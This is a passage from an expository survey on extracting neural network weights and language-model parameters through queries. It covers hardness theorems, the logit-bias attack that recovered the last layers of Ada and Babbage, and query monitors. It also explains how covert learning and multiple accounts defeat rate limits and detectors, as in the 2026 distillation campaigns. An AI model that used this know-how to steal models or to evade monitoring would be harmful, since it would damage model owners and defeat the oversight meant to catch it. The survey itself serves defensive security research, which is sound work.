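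A threshold circuit is close to a neural network. Each gate outputs 1 if the sum of its inputs is large enough, and a few ReLU units can imitate a gate. But the circuit accepts only bits, while the attacks in earlier sections submit arbitrary real numbers. Earlier hardness results did not cover real-valued inputs. These inputs matter because Gerault and colleagues used values between 0 and 1 to recover the key from a natural network version of AES in every trial.

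In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved what they believe is the first hardness result for learning from queries over continuous inputs. Suppose that ReLU networks with L hidden layers, of size polynomial in the number of inputs d, can compute a pseudorandom function from d bits to one bit. Then no polynomial-time attacker can learn all polynomial-size networks with L + 2 hidden layers from exact answers to queries of its choice. The attacker cannot guarantee even a rough copy with an average squared error of 1/16 on inputs drawn from a normal distribution. For comparison, always answering one half would give an error of at most 1/4.

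The depth at which hardness begins depends on the assumption.

- The decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption concerns a problem about powers in modular arithmetic. If it holds, four layers of threshold gates can compute a pseudorandom function, so networks with six hidden layers are hard to learn.
- The Learning with Errors assumption is that linear equations are hard to solve when each contains a small random error. If it holds, networks with some larger fixed number of hidden layers are hard to learn.

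The proof has to turn a secret function f of bits into a function of real numbers without leaking information about f. It uses a construction that Daniely and Vardi (2021) devised in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* for learners who see only random examples. The network first converts each real input into a bit, 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. A ReLU network can't jump from 0 to 1, so it uses a steep ramp. If the ramp rises from 0 at −0.1 to 1 at 0.1, inputs between these values produce fractions, which could leak information about f.

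To prevent this, the network contains a detector for each input. The detector gives 1 when the input is within 0.1 of zero and falls to 0 as the distance grows to 0.2. The final output is

max(0, f(ramped inputs) − sum of the detectors).

For the input (0.7, −1.3), the ramps give the bits 1 and 0, the detectors give zero, and the output is f(1, 0). For (0.05, −1.3), the first ramp gives 0.75, which is not a bit. The first detector subtracts 1, and f is at most 1, so the output is zero. For (0.15, −1.3), the ramps again give 1 and 0, the first detector gives 0.5, and the output is max(0, f(1, 0) − 0.5).

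In every case, someone who knew only f(1, 0) could work out the answer, because the ramps and detectors are not secret. A query with real numbers therefore gives the attacker no more information than a query with bits, and a pseudorandom function is secure against queries with bits. The construction also defeats attacks that measure slopes, because the detectors produce all the slopes and corners in the output, so these reveal nothing about the key beyond the value of f.

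The theorem applies only to efficient attackers. An attacker with enough computing power to try every key would need only about as many one-bit answers as the key has bits. The theorem is also asymptotic, so it gives no safe number of queries for a network of a particular size. To get one, an owner would have to choose a specific pseudorandom function and trust a concrete estimate of its security, as engineers do with AES.

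### Shallow networks are learnable

For networks with one hidden layer, the theoretical results favour the attacker. Chen, Klivans and Meka proved that an attacker who gets exact answers can learn any such network in polynomial time. The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of inputs, the number of units, the size of the weights and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted average squared error. log(1/ε) queries would not be enough because of the bump.

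No limited number of queries can recover all the weights of a network if some of its units are nearly identical and their activation boundaries lie too close together to separate. To cover these networks too, Chen, Klivans and Meka showed that a much smaller network can approximate a cluster of similar units, so the attacker needs only one representative of each cluster. The attacker's copy closely matches the original's behaviour but may have different weights and fewer units.

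Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, obtained exact copies by excluding such awkward cases. For a network with d inputs and m hidden units, their algorithm takes on the order of

m × d + m × log(1/δ)

queries, where δ measures how well separated the boundaries and other features of the network are. Adding a tiny random number to each weight is nearly always enough to make δ sufficiently large, so the excluded networks are rare. The attacker does not have to know the number of units in advance, as Shen and colleagues point out. Nor does it have to find each unit's active side, because one extra linear term in the copy makes up for all the wrong choices.

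The first part of the formula, m × d, is almost exactly the number of weights. For 784 inputs and 128 units, it is about 100,000, while the counting bound gives about 39,000 queries at 25 bits per weight. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the formula leaves out a constant factor and assumes exact arithmetic. Still, no lower bound far above one query per weight can hold for typical networks of this kind when the answers are exact, because the algorithm would be a counterexample.

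Daniely and Granot also considered an attacker who can submit only non-negative inputs and needs the copy to be correct only on those inputs. The number of queries then rises to the order of m × d × log(1/δ), so the restriction adds at most a logarithmic factor in this setting. However, the attacker can still make the inputs as large and as precise as it wants.

The counting bound is a useful check on such results. Ozer and Yun state a theorem by Milli and others in which the number of queries depends on the number of hidden units and the separation between them, but not on the number of inputs. The counting bound rules this out if each answer is a single number of fixed length, since every extra input adds weights to recover. According to Jagielski and colleagues, Milli and others assumed that the attacker also receives gradients. A gradient contains one slope for each input, so the information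 per answer grows with the number of weights.

Daniely and Granot's algorithm also takes polynomial time for networks with two hidden layers, but under stronger conditions. The first hidden layer must have no more units than the network has inputs, and a change in any first-layer unit must always affect the output. The second condition holds for most networks in which the second layer has at least 3.5 times as many units as the first.

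The following results show how much depends on whether the attacker can choose inputs.

| Hidden layers | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random, slightly noisy answers | Hard under standard cryptographic assumptions |
| 2 | Random, exact answers | Hard if a rounded version of Learning with Errors is hard |
| 1 | Chosen, exact answers | Polynomial time for every network |
| 2 | Chosen, exact answers | Polynomial time under Daniely and Granot's conditions |
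| 6 | Chosen, exact answers | Hard under the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption |

The first row comes from *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024), and the second and last from Chen, Gollakota and colleagues. The theory of chosen queries has a gap between two and five hidden layers. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues think that closing it completely is closely tied to the old open problem of how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a pseudorandom function. Researchers don't know whether three layers of threshold gates are enough.

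### Worst cases and trained networks

The hardness theorem does not protect deep networks trained on real data, even though they have more than six hidden layers. It shows only that no efficient method can learn every network of a certain depth and size. The theorem would still hold if an efficient method learned every network except those with a hidden cipher.

In experiments, Liu and colleagues extracted most of the weights of two small networks with eight hidden layers, even though the hardness proof applies from six. Canales-Martínez and colleagues report that their attack on ReLU networks takes a polynomial number of queries and polynomial time. If the Diffie-Hellman assumption holds, this can't be true of every deep ReLU network. The attack relies on properties that trained networks often have and the networks in the proof lack, such as activation boundaries that the attacker can reach.

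*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point about an earlier theorem on threshold networks. The theorem shows that, without assumptions about the data, a sufficiently expressive class of networks can contain prediction problems as hard as breaking a cipher, but it does not show that practical neural networks are unlearnable.

There is also reason to expect trained networks to differ from networks built to contain a cipher, because training is itself an efficient way of learning from examples. Training a network to recognise cats works because photographs of cats have regularities that carry over to new photographs. A pseudorandom function has no regularities that an efficient learner could use, so training on examples of its outputs would never produce a network that predicts new ones. Someone has to write the cipher into the weights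 deliberately. However, this argument applies best to matching a network's accuracy. It doesn't show that a trained network's exact weights are easy to recover. The rarely switching units that Ito and colleagues found illustrate this limit.

A bound for typical networks would be more relevant than one for the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues cite a result by Das and others that the number of samples needed to learn a network with random weights grows exponentially with depth. But the result covers only statistical-query algorithms, which see noisy averages over the data rather than individual answers. These include many training methods, but not attacks that subtract exact answers at neighbouring inputs.

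A lower bound for statistical-query algorithms may not hold for other algorithms. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues proved, without any cryptographic assumption, that statistical-query algorithms can't efficiently learn all networks with two hidden layers. One of their two proofs uses networks that compute parities, meaning whether the number of ones among certain secret input bits is odd. They call this proof somewhat unconvincing because an ordinary algorithm can discard the uninformative examples and find the secret bits by solving linear equations. An owner who relied on this proof would have a model that is easy to copy, even though the theorem is valid. Their second proof uses networks that seem hard for other algorithms to learn too.

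For a particular trained network, the counting bound is therefore the strongest that these results give, and its value of H must reflect what the attacker knows about the training.

### Can a useful network be made hard to extract?

Carlini and colleagues observed that a network has to be accurate at some task, which makes it harder to design one that withstands queries chosen by an attacker. How seriously accuracy and security conflict depends on what the owner wants to protect.

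An owner could in principle prevent a perfect copy of an image classifier by adding a pseudorandom part that changes the scores only on inputs no customer would send. If the cryptographic assumption held, no efficient attacker could reproduce the whole function. But a thief who wanted only the classifier could ignore the added part, just as a copy that returned zero everywhere could omit the hidden box. The added part would not necessarily protect the original weights either, since an attacker might still measure slopes wherever that part was inactive.

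Some networks are useful because they contain a cipher. Gerault and colleagues mention networks that decrypt their input or check that it is authorised. The key is the main secret in these networks, and the task does not require outsiders to predict the outputs. The key is hard to keep safe when the cipher runs on real numbers. Kim (2026), in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, traces the weakness of simple designs to a layer that mixes the key into the input. A longer key or more rounds of encryption does not remove this weakness.

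Gerault and colleagues also presented a general remedy, which converts any cryptographic function into a ReLU network with a proof of security and correctness. They called the conversion completely practical because it adds a constant number of layers and a number of units that grows linearly. The proof covers every real-valued input, but it assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, which computers don't do.

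In exact arithmetic, adding a number and then subtracting it changes nothing, but in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 because the format has too few digits to represent the sum exactly. A proof that relies on exact identities can therefore fail for some inputs when the network runs on a real machine.

In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (September 2026), Kim and Lee used 128 chosen queries to recover the first round key of a protected AES-128 network, which in AES-128 is the entire key. The protected network is supposed to turn each input into a bit before the cipher uses it, but they found an input value for which this step fails. Such values exist in both common 16-bit formats and in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and the attack worked in all four, so higher precision does not solve the problem.

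Kim and Lee blocked their attack by forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1 before the faulty step. The change affects neither the cipher nor the proof for exact arithmetic. Whether anyone can prove the whole construction secure in finite precision is still open.

The theorem by Chen, Gollakota and colleagues also concerns functions of real numbers, and its detectors have to cancel the leaked fractions exactly. An owner who built such a network would therefore need a separate proof for the arithmetic of the actual machine. The counting bound avoids this problem because it counts only the bit strings that the API returns.

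## What is known about extracting the weights of language models?

The attacks in the earlier sections recovered networks of up to about 100,000 weights. Language models can have billions, and outsiders are known to have extracted only the last layer's weights from a commercial model through its API. That attack works backwards from the output and exploits a linear relation between the scores of different tokens.

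### Why the attacks on ReLU networks do not carry over

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. A step called attention adds information from the lists of earlier tokens to each token's list. The result is a single list called the hidden state. The final layer uses the hidden state to compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The length of the hidden state is the model's width.

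Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* why attacks on ReLU networks fail on language models. Those attacks change an input by a tiny amount and measure the effect, but a language model's input is text, which is made of discrete tokens and can't be changed by such small amounts. Language models also contain components, such as attention, that the networks extracted so far lack, and most use activation functions other than ReLU. APIs return their scores with limited precision. Even the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models has 7 billion parameters, about 70,000 times as many as the network that attackers extracted in 2020.

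Extraction is even harder when an API returns only text, because each token is a random draw. Estimating a probability of one half with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,500 repetitions of the same query.

### What the last layer gives away

Take a toy language model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two. If the hidden state is (a, b), suppose the final layer computes the logits

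2a, b, 2a + b, 2a − b.

The third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is the first minus the second. The hidden state (1, 0) gives the logits 2, 0, 2, 2, and (0, 1) gives 0, 1, 1, −1. Every other output is a weighted sum of these two. For example, (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.2, 0.8, 2.0, 0.4, which is 0.6 times the first output plus 0.8 times the second. An outsider who finds that every output is a weighted sum of the same two has learned that the model's width is two.

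Real models have the same structure. The smallest LLaMA model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but a width of 4,096, so its logits lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 32,000-dimensional space. Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) show in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that it also applies to probabilities, because softmax removes only a constant that all the logits share.

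A set of n lists of logits can't contain more than n independent ones, so measuring a width of d in this way takes at least d complete lists, but hardly any more. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues needed slightly over 2,048 lists. They came within one of the true width for five of the six open models they tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768, and found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

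The same answers reveal the final layer's weights, up to a change of coordinates. In the toy model, a hidden state of (2a, b) would give the same logits if the weights that multiply its first number were half as large. In general, for a weight matrix W, a hidden state x and any invertible matrix G,

W x = (W G)(G⁻¹ x),

so the attacker obtains W G for some unknown G. This leaves more undetermined than in a typical ReLU network, where only the order and scale of the units are free. Carlini and colleagues proved that, for transformers of the usual design, logits alone can't determine W exactly. The way companies store weights might still do so. Large models often keep each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, and just one of the possible matrices would fit that format. Finding it is an NP-hard problem in general, although particular cases may be easier.

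### The last layers of Ada and Babbage

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of the company's models. The table gives the published figures for four of them.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Queries for the last layer | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | Under 20 million | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | Under 40 million | $12 |
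| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | Under 400 million (estimate) | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | Under 400 million (estimate) | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all the widths were right. For Ada and Babbage, the extracted weights differed from the real ones by less than 0.0007 on average, after the researchers accounted for the unknown G. A random matrix would have been off by about 0.02. The researchers did not extract the last layers of the GPT-3.5 models, and they deleted the data from the other models.

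Finlayson and colleagues, who found the same weakness independently, used nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities to estimate the width of GPT-3.5-turbo at between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true value was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty answers can only make the measured width too large. If so, the last layer has about 400 million weights, and the estimate in the table comes to roughly one query per weight, compared with 30 for the ReLU network of 2020. The last layer takes fewer queries per weight because it is linear and each answer contains several scores.

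The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, it has about 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096), or 2% of the total. In the version with 65 billion, the share is 0.4%. In Pythia-70m, an open model with only 70 million parameters, it is 37%. The share falls as models get larger because the last layer grows in proportion to the model's width, while the other layers grow with the square of the width. *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a model has roughly 10 × (number of layers) × (width)² parameters.

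The width is therefore an uncertain clue to a model's size. Finlayson and colleagues thought GPT-3.5-turbo probably used around 7 billion parameters for each token, like most known models of that width. They thought the total could be much higher if different tokens used different parts of the model. They did not think knowing the width would help a competitor improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, and left open whether such attacks add to the threat that distillation already poses.

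### How providers changed their APIs

The attack relied on two ordinary API options. One returned log probabilities for the most likely tokens. The other, logit bias, let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to block unwanted words. By combining the two, an attacker could find the score of any token.

According to the researchers' blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they had the idea in 2020 but did not see a use for it until October 2023. In December they warned the affected companies. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI did so on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited requests that combine the two options. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

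These limits made the attack more expensive but not impossible. According to Carlini and colleagues, the attack is ten times cheaper when both options are available. With both, their best method recovered four logits per query, with 23 bits of precision. With logit bias alone, it needed 3.7 queries per logit and reached 18 bits. They calculated that 3.7 queries is within a factor of two of the theoretical minimum, although this minimum applies to recovering logits, not weights.

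Finlayson and colleagues identified a problem with query limits that apply to each customer separately. One attacker can map the subspace that contains a model's logits and publish the map, which lets anyone reconstruct further complete lists of logits from far fewer queries. For a model like GPT-3.5-turbo, they estimated that each list would take 800 calls instead of 20,000.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no extraction method that would work if a provider removed logit bias, but this would also take away a useful feature. A provider could instead train a new model without the softmax bottleneck. Some researchers had argued that the bottleneck also makes a model's probabilities less accurate. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, argue that it does no such harm where accuracy matters most, which weakens the argument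 that removing it would improve quality. Carlini and colleagues also tried disguising a model's width. They added random numbers to the hidden state of GPT-2 Small, which made it look 1,024 wide without noticeably affecting its predictions.

### What the main APIs return in 2026

OpenAI's reference page still lists options for logit bias and log probabilities, but some of the company's strongest models no longer provide log probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can request them only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which turns off the step-by-step work that precedes its answer. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't.

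In July 2025, by contrast, Google announced log probabilities for Gemini models on its Vertex AI platform (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). Google Cloud recommends using them to spot answers the model may have made up. A developer's forum post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that Google's newer interface seems to lack the option. Anthropic's compatibility layer, as the first section noted, returns only text.

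Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested models on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the services they could reach, 23% returned between 5 and 20 log probabilities per token. These included all the available models from xAI and several from OpenAI. Many others were open models, whose weights are public.

The returned values also fluctuate. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the log probabilities varied around an average. One reason is that a server processes many customers' requests together, which slightly affects the arithmetic for each. Despite this accidental noise, averaging ten answers was enough to detect one extra training step in tests on open models.

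*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) showed that 20 log probabilities from one call also reveal the number format in which a model computes its logits. It found that GPT-4 used a 32-bit format and GPT-4o a 16-bit one. An attacker learns from this how much precision to expect, but does not learn any weights.

### A signature that is expensive to copy

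Nearly all current language models scale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer. If that length is 1 in the toy model, then a² + b² = 1, and the hidden state always lies on a circle. The first two logits are x = 2a and y = b, so they satisfy

x²/4 + y² = 1,

which describes an ellipse. The logits 1.2 and 0.8 pass this test because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Two numbers that someone made up would almost certainly fail it. In a model of width d, the logits lie on a d-dimensional version of an ellipse, whose shape depends on the weights of the last layer.

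*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes using this ellipse to show which model produced an answer, and compares it to the secret key in a message authentication code. Someone who knows the ellipse can easily check whether a list of log probabilities lies on it, but anyone else must find it first. In a test with four open models, each model's answers were several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to any other model's. The test even distinguished the finished version of Olmo 2 from the last version saved before it.

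The general equation of an ellipse in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 coefficients, so an attacker needs about that many answers to copy the ellipse. For a width of 4,096, that is about 8.4 million answers. With fewer, the attacker in the worst case cannot find even one new point on the ellipse, because many different ellipses fit the points already known. Unlike the figures for the attacks above, this is a lower bound, and more computing power does not reduce it.

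The total number of queries is higher, because an API reveals only a few scores at a time and the attacker needs longer prompts as the short ones run out. Finlayson and colleagues put the total on the order of d³ log d. Using OpenAI's September 2025 prices, they estimated that the queries would cost about $1,000 for the small model babbage-002, $150,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4-turbo's prices.

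The attacker must then fit the ellipse to the answers. With known methods, this takes time on the order of d⁶, where d is the model's width, so doubling the width makes this step 64 times slower. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a model of width 64, and extrapolated that doing the same for a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors. They warned against taking the extrapolation too literally, and could not rule out a faster method.

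Finlayson and colleagues call this protection "only polynomial, far from a cryptographic security guarantee". The work of copying an ellipse grows only as a power of the width, whereas adding a few bits to a cipher key multiplies the attacker's work several times with almost no extra work for the owner. The bound also protects only the signature. An attacker who recovered the ellipse would know more about the last layer than the subspace reveals, but nothing about the weights in earlier layers.

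### Beyond the last layer

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack that recovers any layer before the last from a production language model through its API. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for doing so. An attacker who knows the last layer can convert logits back into hidden states, up to the unknown matrix G. But the hidden state is a nonlinear function of the prompt, so counting dimensions does not help recover the earlier layers.

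Theorists have instead asked whether queries can provably copy the behaviour of a whole language model. They treat the model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens and ignore how the model computes it. Learning such a distribution from random samples alone is too hard in general, because even very simple models can contain the noisy parity problem from Vaikuntanathan's lecture. Choosing the queries can remove the difficulty, as in that example.

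Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, assume the kind of access that a text-only API gives. The attacker chooses the beginning of a sequence and receives a random continuation. The theorem covers distributions of low rank, in which a few numbers summarise everything about the beginning that affects what follows. Suppose a model picks English or French at the start and then draws every word independently from a fixed list for that language. Then

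Pr[continuation] = p × Pr[continuation in English] + (1 − p) × Pr[continuation in French],

where p is the probability, given the text so far, that the language is English. Every prediction is a mixture of the same two distributions, so the rank is 2, however long the text is.

Liu and Moitra's algorithm copies a distribution of rank S over sequences of T tokens from a vocabulary of size O, using a number of queries polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, the copy's probability for every event is within η of the original's. An earlier algorithm needed an extra condition on the distribution. The main difficulty was that small errors can grow exponentially as the copy generates tokens, so the algorithm corrects for them at each step. It reproduces the model's behaviour without recovering its weights. The theorem doesn't show that commercial models have low rank in this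 sense.

There is better evidence for a similar property of logits. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) arranged logits in a table where each row contains the scores of possible next tokens after many different continuations of one prompt. The softmax bottleneck limits the scores after a single piece of text, while this table also shows how a prompt affects text much further on. For a wide range of modern models, a few rows were enough to approximate all the others. Golowich and colleagues could also generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

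In a second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) proved that an attacker can learn any model with approximately this property in polynomial time. The attacker again gets a copy of the model's behaviour, which need not share any weights with the original transformer. This is because a model whose table has rank exactly d is equivalent to a much simpler network, which stores d numbers and multiplies them by a fixed matrix for each token it reads. A simplified version of the algorithm learned from a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. The copy wrote of a baby bear, "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the ...".

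The theorem assumes that the attacker can submit any sequence and receive the log probability of every token in the vocabulary. The APIs described above return at most 20 of these values per token or none, although Golowich and colleagues say the assumption reflects common APIs.

The theorem also requires the approximation's average error to fall at least as fast as 1/d^C as the rank d increases, where C is a sufficiently large constant. In Golowich and colleagues' measurements on OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, the error fell only as 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires multiplying the rank by 1,024, so halving the error at rank 500, the highest they tested, would take a rank of about 500,000.

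## Can a rate limit hold an attacker to a query budget?

Suppose someone proved that nobody can copy a certain network's weights with fewer than 10 million queries. The owner would have to make sure that no attacker gets that many answers. Most APIs have rate limits, but these usually restrict how fast one account can send queries, while the proof concerns how many answers one attacker collects in total.

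### Speed, accounts and totals

"Rate limit" can mean a limit on queries per minute or on queries per account. A bound on extraction instead applies to the total number of answers one attacker collects while the model is in service.

A hypothetical provider allows each account 60 queries per minute. This protects its servers from overload, but an account that runs day and night collects 31.5 million answers in a year, about three times the bound of 10 million. The provider also closes every account after 100,000 queries, which limits one account to 1% of the bound. But an attacker with 100 accounts can still collect all 10 million answers, in about 28 hours if the accounts run at the same time.

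The cap of 100,000 limits the attacker's total queries only if the provider knows which accounts belong to the same person. Even if the provider checked everyone's identity and allowed one account each, 100 people could pool their answers, so it would also have to know who was working together.

Encryption avoids this problem because its usage limits apply to the key. The two ends of a TLS connection count the records they have encrypted under one key, regardless of who is listening. The equivalent count for a model is the total number of answers it gives to all customers. The provider can count these without identifying anyone, but in the example it would have to withdraw the model once 100 customers had used their full allowance.

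When a TLS key reaches its limit, the two sides switch to a new one with very little computation, and the old traffic reveals nothing about the new key. A deployed model has no equally easy replacement. The owner could reorder and rescale the units in seconds, but this changes only the stored numbers and not the function, so every answer the attacker has collected remains valid. Fine-tuning changes the function only a little. Retraining from a new random start gives different weights, but it takes as much computation as the first training. It also does little to stop someone copying the model's behaviour, because the new model has to do the same job and the old answers are still good examples of it.

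### Watching what customers ask

A provider that can't tell how many queries each attacker has made can try to recognise attackers by what they send. PRADA, a 2019 monitor, assumes that honest queries follow a normal distribution and that an attacker's queries, which mix real and synthetic inputs, lie unusually close together. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues note that PRADA doesn't work against attackers who send only natural data, such as ordinary photographs.

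Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, asked whether any monitor of this kind could be proven secure. He called a defence complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and prevents them from reverse engineering the model. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a server that refuses every query is sound and one that accepts every query is complete.

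A defence with both properties could give provable security. If attackers can avoid detection only by sending queries that look like random draws from ordinary inputs, they learn about as much as someone who studies random examples. For some kinds of model, learning from random examples is hard even though learning from chosen queries is easy. Karchmer bases the security argument on average-case hardness, meaning that a typical model of the given kind is hard to learn, not just the worst one. This avoids one weakness of the earlier section's lower bounds, which covered only worst cases.

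The argument is less useful for a model trained on ordinary examples, because a thief who wanted only to match its accuracy could learn from similar examples without looking suspicious.

Karchmer's main theorem shows that, for a broad class of models, no monitor has both properties. It rests on these conditions:

- The defence is efficient, so it can't spend an exponential amount of time analysing queries.
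- A decision tree of polynomial size can compute the model.
- The defence satisfies a basic form of completeness.
- The subexponential Learning Parity with Noise assumption holds. This says that the noisy parity problem from Vaikuntanathan's lecture is hard to solve from random examples, even for someone with much more than polynomial time.

Under these conditions, the defence can't be sound. The proof uses Covert Learning, which Canetti and Karchmer introduced in 2021. It lets someone learn from chosen queries while hiding their purpose from anyone who watches. The monitor takes the role that the attacker has in the security game for a cipher. It has to distinguish the attacker's queries from honest ones, and it fails under a hardness assumption of the kind that usually protects secrets. The attacks don't depend on how the particular defence works, and the attacker can choose all the queries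 in advance.

The theorem doesn't cover every deployed model. Karchmer extended Covert Learning to more kinds of input data, but only where the features vary independently and the model depends on a small number of them. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the theorem doesn't cover image classifiers. It also applies only to defences that judge the distribution of a customer's queries. A provider could still cut customers off after a fixed number of queries, however innocent they looked, but it would have to know which accounts the same attacker controlled.

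### Charging for information

Dziedzic and colleagues proposed making suspicious queries require more computation from the customer instead of refusing them. Before a customer can read an answer, their computer has to solve a puzzle, a technique called proof of work. It must find a string of characters that, when added to a text from the server and put through a scrambling function, gives a result starting with k zero bits. The only practical method is trial and error, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, while the server can check a solution with a single calculation. Each extra zero bit doubles the average work, so seven extra bits multiply it by 128.

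The server sets k according to how much information the customer has already obtained. To estimate this, it runs each query through a group of models trained on the owner's data. If they all label a photograph "cat", the answer reveals little about the data and adds little to the customer's total. If they disagree, the answer adds more. In tests with four datasets and eight attacks, attackers' totals grew up to seven times as fast as those of regular users. The puzzles increased the computation attackers needed by a factor of up to 100, and at most doubled it for regular users. Every customer still received accurate answers, which is not the case with the defences that add noise.

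As with a simple cap, an attacker can evade the defence by using many accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues state that it "requires the identification of users", because each customer has a separate total. An attacker who spreads 10,000 queries over 1,000 accounts sends only ten from each, so every account's total stays as low as a new customer's. Dziedzic and colleagues mention that the server could keep one total for everybody, but then honest customers would have to solve harder puzzles because of attackers' queries.

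The estimate also depends on what attackers send. Dziedzic and colleagues modelled a regular user as someone who submits typical inputs in random order, and an attacker with enough typical inputs can do the same. Shafran and colleagues concluded in 2023 that stopping an attacker who knows the exact distribution of real inputs also makes the service worse for customers. Finally, the vote measures what an answer reveals about the training data, and the tests covered only attacks that copy behaviour, so neither shows how much work the puzzles would create for someone who wanted the weights.

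### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers. It is a common and legitimate technique, which AI companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. In 2026 American companies and officials accused Chinese competitors of doing it covertly and on a very large scale. The published figures show how well per-account limits work against a determined organisation.

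According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 exchanges per account. An exchange is a prompt and its response, so it corresponds to one query. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

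In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to US senators. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) puts the alleged total at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes campaigns by seven companies and attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, which overlaps with the earlier period. It also attributes over 23 million to Moonshot in the same three months and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

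For some episodes, Anthropic published both the number of exchanges and the number of accounts, so we can calculate the average number of exchanges per account.

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 45 days, April to June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba | Peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 860 |
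| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 |

Even on Alibaba's peak day, the average account sent one request every 100 seconds, so the hypothetical provider's limit of 60 per minute would not have slowed it. Some accounts may have been much busier, but the organisers could have spread the requests more evenly if those accounts had hit the limit.

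Bans didn't limit the totals either. Many of the accounts belonged to proxy services, which resell access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic reports that a new account replaced each one it banned. When it later banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Some accounts in that group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even a correct count for one account could include several attackers' queries.

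According to Anthropic, SenseTime got some of the data without sending any queries, by buying records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The vendors had obtained the records through intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges. Even a provider that knew who held every account could not have counted those answers against SenseTime's query budget. To protect against such purchases, a query bound would have to cover every answer the model gives to anyone.

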